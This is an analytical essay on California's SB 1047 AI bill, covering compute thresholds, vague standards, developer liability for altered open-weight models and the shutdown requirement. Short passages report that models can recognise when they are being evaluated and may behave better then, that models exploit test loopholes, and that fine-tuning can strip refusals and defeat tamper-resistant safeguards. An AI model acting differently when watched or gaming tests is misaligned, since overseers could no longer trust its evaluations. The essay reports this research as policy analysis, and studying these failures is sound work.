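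Among models trained at about the same time and by similar methods, those trained with more compute are generally more capable. Compute is a poor measure of capability across several years, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. A compute threshold therefore needs frequent revision, probably downwards, but SB 1047 allowed none before 2027.

Governor Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, later made the choice between thresholds and actual risks central to the debate. The mid-2025 draft of Wiener's next bill on the subject, SB 53, still used a very high computing threshold to determine which developers it covered, according to the California State Assembly. Amendments that September added a second test, annual revenue above $500 million, which stayed in the final law. A revenue test is easy to apply and selects companies that can afford to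 comply, but it does little to identify which models are dangerous.

### State or federal rules

Sherman's warning about "regulatory fragmentation" is a stronger objection to a law on models than to a law on uses. A company can switch off a feature for customers in one state, but it trains a model once and releases the same weights everywhere. California's rules on training and testing would in practice have governed models that people used in Ohio, whose voters had no say in the rules.

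Google's position on this was close to Meta's. Walker's June post praised the federal government's approach and endorsed five bills in Congress, including the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act. PYMNTS described the bills' aims as advancing standards, promoting American leadership and encouraging innovation. SB 1047 had different aims, so Google was not proposing that Congress impose the same duties instead. Walker has since told Lawfare that Google wants a middle path between no regulation and heavy regulation.

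The trade coalition objected that SB 1047 conflicted with federal policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers of models that posed serious national security risks to notify the government and share their safety test results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was writing guidelines for such tests. In a letter of 8 May, published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), the coalition asked California to let NIST finish first. It also wanted national and international standards to take precedence over anything the proposed Frontier Model Division might write.

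The bill did take some account of federal work. Under the March draft, developers were to incorporate applicable NIST guidance, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Wiener told Lovely that he would prefer "one strong federal law", but he did not expect Congress to pass one. He also warned that Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal Biden's order, The Markup reported.

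He was right about the order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The California Chamber of Commerce had cited safety standards written under the order when it assured Newsom in September 2024 that the federal government was taking action.

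## Were the bill's standards too vague to follow?

Sherman's complaint about "standards that don't exist" covers two problems. A company can't be sure how a court will interpret a word like "reasonable" in a statute. And even if it knew exactly what the court required, it might have no test that could show its model was safe enough.

Reporters quoted nothing from Google's letter on either problem. The trade coalition gave the fullest version of the objection in its letter of 8 May, published by SIIA, calling the bill's standards "overbroad, vague, and impractical, if not simply infeasible". More than 130 startup founders and the incubator Y Combinator also warned that "vague language" could "kill California tech", according to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

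### The disputed phrases

Before training, a developer had to write a protocol that would give "reasonable assurance" against producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The June draft defined this phrase only as something short of full or practical certainty. Developers therefore knew that they didn't have to prove a model safe, but not how much assurance would be enough. Accountants use the same phrase for the high but not absolute confidence that an audit should provide, but they have detailed standards for reaching it, and AI developers had nothing similar.

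Some opponents read "reasonable assurance" as a demand for certainty. A coalition letter published in June by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) claimed that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed such claims among the main distortions of the debate. Researchers at Caltech had correctly called such a guarantee virtually impossible, but the bill didn't require one. Brookings did accept that "reasonable assurance" was less established in law than "reasonable care", which replaced it in August.

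The bill also gave no figure for an "unreasonable risk". In negligence cases, courts decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing it against the burden of reducing it. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under his formula, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

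Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would lower the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point. It would avoid $5 million of expected losses, so leaving it out would be careless. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would avoid $500,000, and a sensible company could do without it. Courts seldom do the calculation so literally, but the example shows that the decision depends on how much the safeguard lowers the chance of an attack. A developer could estimate the safeguard's cost, and the bill gave a rough size for the loss, but nobody in 2024 could estimate that reduction with any confidence.

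The list of critical harms ended with other grave harms "of comparable severity", a phrase the coalition also singled out. It was unclear whether this would cover a crop disease, designed using a model, that destroyed a billion dollars' worth of harvests but killed nobody. The clause on biological weapons required mass casualties, and the $500 million clauses covered only cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. Courts usually read general words at the end of a list in light of the specific items before them, and the harm also had to be to public safety and security, but neither point settles whether the crop disease would count. The draft also didn't say how many deaths made "mass casualties".

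A developer that seriously tested whether its model could help with weapons and cyberattacks would have covered most of what the phrase could plausibly include, so this uncertainty matters less than it seems to. The requirement to name the tests was much harder to satisfy.

### Which tests would have been "sufficient"?

The protocol had to identify tests and results that would be "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" about both the model and its derivatives. Meta's claim that no benchmarks existed for this was false as stated. In December 2023, Meta itself had published CyberSecEval, which tests whether a language model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. In March 2024, the Center for AI Safety and its academic partners published WMDP, a set of several thousand multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

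But a high score on the WMDP benchmark shows only that a model can answer questions about facts a weapon-maker would need. It isn't enough to show whether a beginner could use the model to make a weapon, which also takes laboratory skill and materials.

A more direct test compares people who have the model with people who don't. OpenAI ran one in January 2024 with 100 participants, half biology experts and half students. They worked on tasks involved in creating a biological threat, some with only the internet and others with GPT-4 as well. The participants with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. The New York Times, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, summarised this and similar studies as showing that current AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines.

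Developers could run relevant tests but had no agreed pass mark. If the participants with the model had done 10 percent better, the bill would have left the developer to decide whether that was an unreasonable risk, and a court might later have disagreed.

Reassuring test results are also hard to interpret. Testing can confirm that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failure shows only that the model didn't complete it with those instructions and tools, and someone else may find a better way to ask. Brookings, which was defending the bill against its critics, acknowledged that it is hard to bring out the full capabilities of large models and that good practice for doing so was still developing.

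Derivative models made the bill's standards harder to follow. The tests had to account for changes people might make to a model after training, a requirement that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) kept when it rewrote the bill in June. A developer could imitate some of these changes by fine-tuning its own model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then testing the result, but it couldn't test every tool, data set or piece of software that someone might later combine with the model. This was the most serious form of the objection for companies that release their models' weights, as Meta does.

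### The limited duty exemption

Earlier drafts had a plainer defect, which the committee removed a week before Sherman wrote his letter. Those drafts let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill's duties if it had reasonable assurance that its model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, after allowing a "reasonable margin for safety". The coalition complained in May that nobody could tell how close was too close or how wide the margin had to be.

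The developer also had to decide all this before training, when there was no model to examine. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a company had to know whether a model qualified before training it, but could only find out by training it. The committee quoted this passage in its analysis and agreed that the provision put developers in an impossible position.

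The chamber also claimed that the bill prevented companies from training frontier models at all, which was an exaggeration. The exemption was optional, and a developer without one could still train a model after putting the required protections in place, subject to a further condition on risk.

A developer could also qualify by comparing its new model with an existing one. It had to expect the new model to do worse on all the relevant benchmarks and to be no more capable in general. The existing model had to be either exempt itself or outside the bill and plainly lacking hazardous capabilities. A company some way behind the leaders could make that forecast fairly well, but one building the most capable model yet had nothing to compare it with. If a good-faith forecast turned out wrong, the developer remained in compliance as long as it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training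 and stopped operating the model until it met the full set of duties.

The further, more troublesome condition barred a developer without an exemption from starting to train a model if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. This too required the developer to judge a model that didn't yet exist. The committee's rewrite deleted both the condition and the exemption.

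Another reason the committee abolished the exemption was that the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them completely. The drawback was that a company well behind the leaders lost an easy exemption and would have had to prepare a protocol and assess the risks like everyone else.

Ronak Daylami of the chamber told the June hearing that the rewrite had made the bill more straightforward, but she still objected to "impossible pre-training requirements", including the shutdown capability, according to the CalMatters transcript. Developers would also still have had to name their tests and the results needed to pass before training began, which is demanding but not circular. Drug companies decide how they will judge a trial before they enrol patients, so that they can't set a pass mark they already know the results meet.

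### Does the law need more precise standards?

The usual legal reply to the vagueness objection is that negligence law already uses a reasonableness standard. Drivers and surgeons must take reasonable care even though no statute lists every mistake they might make. Brookings pointed out that existing law imposed the same duty on AI developers, so the final bill largely clarified what the duty meant for the biggest models. Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode Justice, likewise told the June hearing that the bill would clarify developers' duty of care by building on existing law.

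This is a good answer to people who think "reasonable" is too vague a word for a statute, but a weaker one to Meta. Surgeons can look to decades of court decisions and to what other surgeons do. But no court had decided what care a developer should take to keep a model from helping someone build a weapon, and only a few companies had any practices to compare. Negligence cases also normally begin with an injury, while the June draft would have let the attorney general sue over inadequate precautions before anyone had been hurt. A court would then have had to judge the precautions without an accident to show what had gone wrong.

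The June rewrite helped somewhat. The Frontier Model Division was to issue guidance and best practices and to propose model jury instructions for cases under the act. Developers would have had to "consider" relevant guidance from the division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting bodies. Earlier drafts had required them to implement all "covered guidance", including industry best practices, which the coalition complained nobody could yet identify. The change removed one vague duty, but it also meant that following the guidance would not necessarily protect a company in court.

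Brookings saw an advantage in letting developers write their own protocols, since they could adapt their tests as the technology changed. Writing the tests of 2024 into the statute would have given companies more certainty, but those tests would soon have gone out of date. The disadvantage is that a developer that chooses its own tests doesn't find out whether they are good enough until the attorney general or a court reviews them.

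### What had Google and Meta already promised?

In response to the companies, Wiener said, "The CEOs of Meta, Google, of OpenAI - all of them - have volunteered to testing," and that the bill asked them to do just that. He was speaking to the New York Times, in a report that the NZ Herald reprinted.

In July 2023, Google, Meta and five other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House to have people inside and outside the company test their systems before release, including for dangers in biology and cybersecurity. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, both were among 16 companies that agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

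A company's voluntary promise to test its models is strong evidence that testing is possible, because a company shouldn't promise something it thinks nobody can do. The Seoul promise weakens Meta's objection in particular, since a company that can decide which risks are "intolerable" should be able to make some sense of the bill's word "unreasonable".

But promising to run tests is different from promising that the tests will provide reasonable assurance. A company also decides for itself whether it has kept a voluntary promise, and if its tests prove inadequate, it can improve them and explain what happened. Meta had not yet published its framework in June 2024, so Wiener was relying on a promise rather than a record of carrying it out.

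Anthropic told lawmakers that it had applied its own safety policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for a company able to train a covered model. It still asked for changes to the bill, so its experience supports the bill's testing requirements more than its enforcement provisions. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies called testing the most powerful models for severe harms "feasible and appropriate" in a letter reported by Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

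Opponents used the same promises to argue for leaving the issue to the federal government. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) said many of its members had joined the White House commitments because they supported a national approach. Joining the commitments for that reason is consistent with opposing a state law, but hard to reconcile with the claim that the testing was infeasible.

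Wiener wanted a law instead of relying on companies' promises. He told the June hearing that even if every company meant to keep its word, nobody knew who would be running those companies in a year or five years, or how much pressure their leaders would be under to make a profit.

### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's answer

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, shared industry's objection that the science was immature. In a 7 August letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she described the science of AI safety as "still in its infancy" and the available standards, benchmarks and evaluations as "significantly underdeveloped". She wrote that developers did not yet have the standardised evaluations they needed to confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm, yet the bill based liability on unfinished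 guidance. She supported some of the bill's provisions, including CalCompute research and the whistleblower protections, but asked the legislature to put the whole bill aside for further study.

Wiener replied four days later in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He argued that the standards were not as absent as she claimed, pointing to the Seoul commitments and a detailed draft that NIST had just issued on managing the misuse of powerful models. He acknowledged that the field was still evolving, and said the bill's references to NIST and industry practice would let the bill evolve too. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until standards were completely clear.

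Lofgren overstated the bill's requirements when she wrote that firms would have to "adhere to" voluntary guidance. By then, the June rewrite required firms only to consider it. But Wiener's evidence didn't answer her main point. He cited a draft on managing risk and a promise to write safety frameworks, and neither is an evaluation that a developer can use to determine whether a model is dangerous. He also argued against a more extreme position than hers, because a legislator can ask for better tests without waiting for perfect ones.

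Lofgren and Wiener disagreed mainly about what to do in the meantime. Lofgren thought there was little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, so she saw little harm in waiting. Wiener thought models were quickly becoming more capable of helping with biological weapons, so he preferred imperfect tests to none.

On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats credited the August amendments with "additional flexibility and clarity" but still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic construction. SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade associations, told Newsom on 30 August that measurement science was still at a very early stage and that NIST's AI Safety Institute should develop the standards.

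### Frameworks and tests since 2024

Both companies have since written down how they judge whether a model is dangerous. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research and models that might undermine human control. Google runs tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels.

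Meta's Frontier AI Framework followed in February 2025 and covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta starts from a catastrophe and works out what an attacker would need a model to do. If a model would uniquely enable the attack, Meta classes the risk as critical and stops development. If the model would give significant help but not enable the whole attack, Meta classes the risk as high and does not release the model until safeguards have reduced the risk.

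"Significant" is no more precise than "unreasonable". Meta also explained in the framework that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to give definitive numerical measures of risk, so senior staff would decide after hearing from researchers. That fits what Sherman told Wiener eight months earlier. But it also shows that, at least when Meta was making the judgment, it could set up a procedure for assessing catastrophic risk without the benchmarks it had said were missing.

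Public standards have developed similarly. NIST issued a second draft of its misuse guidance in January 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, calls for developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them rigorously and define which risks they will accept. Google signed the code and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties.

Researchers have found serious weaknesses in the tests themselves. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16 percent used statistical tests when comparing models. Without statistical tests, readers can't tell whether a small difference in scores reflects ability or chance. Many of the benchmarks also didn't clearly define what they were supposed to measure.

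*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, examines a different weakness. They showed models a mixture of test exchanges and real ones and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than with a real user.

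The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that it had become harder to test models reliably before release, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers now have far more tests than they did in June 2024, but a good result still may not show whether a model is safe to release.

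## Should a developer answer for what others do with its model?

However well Meta tests a Llama model, somebody else can download the weights and train the model to behave differently. This possibility was behind Sherman's complaint about "disproportionate obligations on model developers". SB 1047 placed duties on developers and gave the attorney general power to enforce them, while ordinary negligence law applied to AI developers with or without the bill. Opponents often conflated the duties, the enforcement power and negligence law by saying that the bill would punish companies for other people's crimes.

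### Duties, enforcement and ordinary negligence

SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions, such as putting safeguards in place and withholding a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Failing to take them would have been a violation even if no one was harmed. A developer that took them would have complied with these rules even if a criminal later used its model in a catastrophe.

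The attorney general could sue only over a breach. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed text listing factors for juries to consider in such cases, including how rigorous the developer's safety protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, and whether following it fully might have avoided the harm. These factors concern the developer's own fault. The California Chamber of Commerce had told the committee that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, instead of "automatically defaulting to the developer". The bill did not make developers automatically liable, and it left the user's own liability unchanged.

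Negligence law gives injured people a claim of their own. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted in its analysis of the bill. The family of someone killed in an AI-assisted attack could have sued Google or Meta in 2024, and SB 1047 expressly preserved that right. The family would have had to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness was a substantial factor in the death. An attacker's crime makes causation harder to prove, because courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime by someone else as the only legal cause. They are less willing to do so when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a shop sells a gun to a customer who has just threatened to shoot someone.

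Wiener relied on this existing law in a letter of 1 July to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size, and that the liability in SB 1047 was "profoundly smaller and more narrow". The bill's liability was narrower in who could sue and which models it covered.

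Wiener's letter overstated the limits on when the state could sue. It said the attorney general could act only if a developer had failed to test its model or reduce a catastrophic risk, and "if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill did require actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety before a court could order a developer to delete a model. But neither the June text nor the 3 July draft, which replaced it two days after the letter, put that condition on the civil penalty. A developer that skipped its tests could have faced a fine even if nobody misused the model. Wiener may have been describing how he expected the attorney general to behave, but a company's lawyers would have relied on the text.

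Jaikumar Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, replied on 2 August that software developers had little exposure to liability under existing law (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). He argued that a contract usually governs their relations with users, and that courts often defer to the contract by barring negligence claims for purely financial losses. This is a fair account of disputes between a software company and its customers, but it applies poorly to a poisoned city, whose residents have no contract with the developer and whose injuries are not purely financial. His better point was that fines tied to the cost of computing and orders to delete a model went beyond the normal remedies for negligence.

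SB 1047 might also have made negligence cases easier to win, an effect Wiener's letter did not mention. In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence if the breach causes the kind of injury the law exists to prevent. Victims could not have sued under SB 1047 itself, but they might have used a breach of it in negligence lawsuits. The annual certificates could have helped them too, because each would have had to describe the critical harms the model might cause.

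### How large were the penalties?

For the June hearing, the Assembly committee described a maximum penalty of 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. The text printed two days later based the penalty only on the cost of the computing used in training. For a developer that spent $100 million on that computing and $20 million on data, the change would have lowered the maximum fine from $12 million to $10 million for a first violation and from $36 million to $30 million for a later one. Neither fine could apply to a violation before 2026.

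Meta's revenue in 2023 was about $135 billion, or $10 million roughly every 40 minutes, so a first fine of $10 million would not have been enough to stop it from releasing Llama online. Damages were the larger financial risk. A court could also award compensation to people harmed by a violation, and the bill's definition of a critical cyberattack began at $500 million of damage, 50 times the first fine.

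The July draft would also have stopped developers from passing this liability on by contract. Meta's licence for Llama required users to cover the company's losses if a third party sued over their use of the model. Under the draft, Meta could not have enforced this term for liability arising from its own breach of the act. Even without the draft, the term offered Meta little protection in a catastrophe, because few attackers could pay $500 million.

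### One attack by two routes

Suppose a stranger uses a covered model to plan a cyberattack on a regional power grid. The model supplies precise instructions that are not publicly available, and the attack does $600 million of damage.

If the attacker reached the model through Google's servers, Google would have been able to intervene at several points. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could enable such an attack and add reasonable safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and scanning requests for signs of an attack. During the attack, it could have closed the account. It would have had to report the incident to the state within 72 hours of learning about it, and could then have fixed the weakness for every user at once.

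If the attorney general had sued, the main issue would have been Google's precautions. The company could have produced its test results, logs and a record of its response. If the court had found a breach, it could have imposed a fine and, because there was real damage, ordered Google to change or shut down the model. The grid's owner could have separately sued Google for negligence, and prosecutors could have charged the attacker.

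Now suppose the attacker downloads a covered Llama model, fine-tunes it for a few hours so that it stops refusing, and runs it on rented machines. The attacker has committed a crime but is not a "developer" under SB 1047, because the fine-tuning is far too small to count. A person who shared the altered copy online would not be a developer either. Under the bill, the copy is a derivative of Meta's model, so Meta would have had to consider it when assessing risks and choosing safeguards. But since Meta does not control the copy, it would have had no duty to shut it down and probably none to report the incident.

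To win, the attorney general would have had to show that Meta fell short before release. For example, Meta might never have tested whether fine-tuning could remove the model's refusals, or it might have removed them, found that the model could then help attack power grids, and published the weights anyway. Meta might have replied that the model added little to what a skilled attacker could already do. The court would have been judging a decision Meta made months earlier, before it knew anything about this attacker.

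### Why open weights made the duty harder

Once people download Llama's weights, Meta can't recall the weights, stop people from training away the model's refusals, see what they ask it, or cut off their access. If Meta later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

Google has some of the same problems with its small open models. Customers can also fine-tune some Gemini models, but they do this on Google's servers, where Google can inspect the training data and test the result.

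The June rewrite of the bill made Meta's responsibility for altered copies of its models clearer. Earlier drafts had exempted derivatives from most duties, and the Assembly committee noticed that a developer could avoid those duties by copying its own model onto different hardware and calling the copy an exempt derivative. To prevent this, the committee made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives, but the new wording also applied to copies of Llama made by people outside Meta.

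The change was smaller than it looks, because the earlier drafts already required safeguards against misuse through derivatives. Those drafts also required developers to set "reasonable requirements" for people who built derivatives, and the rewrite dropped that provision. It had at least left room for companies that built on a model to possibly help prevent misuse. In May, a trade coalition had complained in a letter published by SIIA (2024) that the bill ignored the AI "value chain", the series of companies between a model's developer and its final users.

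The letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) carried particular weight because EleutherAI trains open models and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing them. The three organizations asked Wiener to reconsider the requirement to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives. They wrote that a developer acting in good faith might find such outcomes "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify".

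Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One method simulates attacks during training to make the model harder to retrain for harmful purposes. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested such safeguards and found that small changes in the attack could defeat them.

Another method leaves dangerous material out of the original training data, so that fine-tuning has less to bring back. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text and kept their unrelated abilities, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They were also far smaller than any model SB 1047 would have covered, so the result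 may not carry over to larger ones.

Work like this affects what counts as a "reasonable" safeguard. In June 2024, Meta could have claimed with some justification that nobody knew how to make an open model resist tampering. If filtering proves cheap and effective for large models, a developer that doesn't use it will find it harder to make that claim.

### The fine-tuning threshold

Under the June text, the original developer's responsibility for a copy ended once someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, 30 percent of the threshold for a new model.

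The previous draft had set the limit at 25 percent of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that was 2.5 × 10^25, so the June figure of 3 × 10^25 kept the original developer responsible for slightly longer. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the limit fell from 2.5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, only 3 percent of the original computing. The fixed figure therefore favoured the developers of very large models.

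In practice, hardly anyone would have reached either limit. The roughly 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning that can begin to change a model's behaviour take very little computing. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, at six operations per parameter per token, the total is:

6 × 405 billion × 200,000 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

The bill's limit was about 62 million times higher. To reach it, someone would have had to fine-tune the model on around 12 trillion tokens, close to the leaked figure of 13 trillion for GPT-4's whole training. At the 2024 price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, that would have cost about $30 million. That is a lot to spend on altering a free model, so Meta would have remained responsible for nearly every altered copy of a covered Llama.

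The Frontier Model Division could have lowered the limit starting in 2027, but that would have caused other problems. With a limit of 10^18 operations, a small firm adapting Llama for legal work could easily have become the developer of a covered model, and would then have had to write a safety protocol and pay for audits. An attacker who used slightly more than 10^18 operations to remove the refusals would also have become the developer. Meta would then have stopped being responsible for that copy, even though the attacker would not have written a safety protocol.

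The underlying problem is that a count of operations measures how much training someone did, not how that training changed the model. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a different rule in the AI LEAD Act, a federal liability bill they introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, a company that deploys an AI product could be held liable as its developer if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the product. This rule ties responsibility more closely to the change, but it gives companies less certainty. They can estimate operations in advance, whereas they may have to wait for a court to decide what counts as "substantial".

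Ramaswamy misread the threshold in two ways. He wrote that practically anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law, but someone who made a small modification had no duties, which stayed with the original developer. He also argued that the bill would soon reach many startups because at least three existing models, including Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, were above 3 × 10^25 operations. That figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. A new model had to exceed 10^26 operations to be covered, and no Llama model had done so.

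Bloomberg Law reported that Wiener had by then promised to state explicitly that open-source developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially fine-tuned.

### The dispute over full shutdown

The Assembly committee called the requirement that a developer be able to shut down its models "a source of constant consternation" among open-source developers. They feared that Meta would have to build a kill switch into every copy of Llama, which would be pointless because anyone with the weights could try to remove it.

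The early drafts gave them reason to worry. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the shutdown requirement as an ability to stop a model and all its copies and derivatives "on all computers and storage devices". The text before the June rewrite was narrower, covering computers controlled by the developer or by a company running a computing cluster. Read literally, that still included a copy of Llama that a stranger was running in a rented data centre. The text then made an exception for models released under licences that the developer neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. This was presumably meant for standard licences like Llama's, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it was needlessly hard to interpret.

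The June rewrite narrowed the definition to stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the 18 June hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript. In his July letter, he wrote that he had never intended the requirement to cover models that were no longer under the developer's control, and that the amendment made this "crystal clear".

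Ramaswamy disagreed, arguing that the words "controlled by a developer" described only derivatives, so a developer still had to be able to shut down a covered model wherever it was. His grammar was right, but he overlooked the bill's definition of a derivative, which included an unmodified copy of a covered model. A downloaded copy of a Llama model was therefore a derivative even before anyone altered it, and Meta did not control it. Wiener had the better reading, though he could have made the point clearer by applying the words "controlled by a developer" to covered models as well as derivatives.

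Ramaswamy also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch. That would be a serious danger if the switch were inside the model, but the June text allowed developers to put it in the hardware instead. He was right that businesses relying on a covered model could suddenly lose access if a court ordered a shutdown. That risk fell on customers of hosted models such as Gemini, since a startup with its own copy of Llama could have kept using it.

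Limiting the shutdown requirement to copies a developer controlled spared Meta an impossible task, but it did not change the duties that most troubled open-source developers. Y Combinator had said that the shutdown and safety evaluation requirements could together amount to a ban on open-source AI. Wiener replied by explaining the shutdown limit and listing the places the bill gave the open-source community on official bodies, but he did not explain how a developer should evaluate the risk from copies that strangers might alter.

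### Would Meta have stopped publishing weights?

Sherman had warned that SB 1047 would discourage open releases. Other opponents went further and predicted that releases would stop. In the letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics, the coalition called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. Critics told Bloomberg Law that their ultimate fear was that companies like Meta would close off their models.

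Understanding AI explained how Meta might end up withholding its model weights even if the bill did not strictly require it to. Suppose a Llama model contributes to a $500 million cyberattack but has also helped thousands of companies find and fix weaknesses in their systems. It was unclear whether Meta could defend the release by pointing to those benefits. Corporate lawyers tend to advise caution when a rule is uncertain and the potential loss is huge, and the cautious choice would have been to withhold the weights.

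Meta would probably have been allowed to argue that an open model's benefits to the public justified releasing it. In negligence law, the burden of a precaution includes whatever people lose because of it, and people lose a lot when a developer withholds a useful model. Even so, startups and researchers receive much of the benefit of an open model, while Meta would have paid the damages. A company with those incentives may withhold a model whose benefits to the public outweigh its risks.

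Without liability, Meta's incentives favor release too strongly, because it gains commercially from publishing its models while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Nathan Calvin, senior counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argued in a San Francisco Chronicle story reprinted by Government Technology that a company that imposed so severe a risk on the public without good justification should be prepared to take responsibility for the consequences. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped companies from releasing a model, that would be "a sign that they should have been stopped".

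Whether he was right depends on how dangerous the altered models would be. If a few hours of fine-tuning could turn a model into a competent assistant for bioterrorists, publishing it would be reckless and a law that discouraged publication would be justified. If the same fine-tuning only made a chatbot rude, discouraging publication would deprive the public of a valuable resource for very little added safety. Meta also had choices between full release and none. It could have published a model just below the threshold, or offered its largest model as a hosted service first and watched how people misused it before deciding whether to release the weights. We can't tell from its releases since 2024 which it would have chosen, because SB 1047 never took effect.

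### Cars, trucks and word processors

Both sides compared AI models with cars. Ahmed Banafa, the San José State professor, told the Chronicle that when a defective car injures someone, the maker is liable, not the driver. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said the bill would be like holding carmakers liable for every accident caused by drivers who had modified their cars.

Banafa's comparison works best for a model that malfunctions, as a faulty seat belt does. A model that helps an attacker is doing what its user wants. Midha's comparison is closer to misuse, and it includes someone else changing the product. But "every accident" greatly exaggerates the bill, which covered only catastrophes and made a developer pay only if it had broken one of its duties.

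California law also holds carmakers responsible for more than Midha implied. Under the state's standard jury instructions, a later modification or misuse excuses a manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Meta could reasonably foresee that users would remove Llama's refusals. But courts have not settled whether a file of model weights counts as a product.

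Other opponents chose comparisons in which the tool contributes almost nothing to the crime. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade group Chamber of Progress imagined a hacker who writes his own malicious code and asks an AI model only for the accompanying email. The group suggested the developer might face a perjury investigation, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. The Mozilla letter gave the example of a word processor used to write a ransom note.

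The perjury argument is wrong because an officer who signs an honest certificate doesn't commit perjury when a customer commits a crime. Ramaswamy worried, more realistically, that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk and would protect themselves by listing every danger they could think of, making the certificates much less informative.

The robber in the Mustang could have used any car, and the kidnapper could have written the ransom note in pencil. SB 1047 partly allowed for such cases. Information that was already publicly accessible did not count towards a critical harm, and the July draft also excluded cases in which other software did the damage and the covered model did not materially contribute. An email that a model wrote on request might fall outside both exclusions, but an ordinary phishing attack would be far too small to qualify as a critical harm.

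Understanding AI's example was harder to dismiss. A truck full of fertiliser and diesel fuel can become a bomb, and no manufacturer could certify that its trucks would never be used that way. The bill did not require certainty, though, and a truck is only one easily replaced part of the weapon. A model could explain how to build the bomb and answer questions when the attacker got stuck. Whether a developer should answer for the result therefore depends largely on how much help its model gives beyond what an attacker could get elsewhere. The studies comparing the models of 2024 with search engines suggested that this extra help was small, but SB 1047 was written for larger models.

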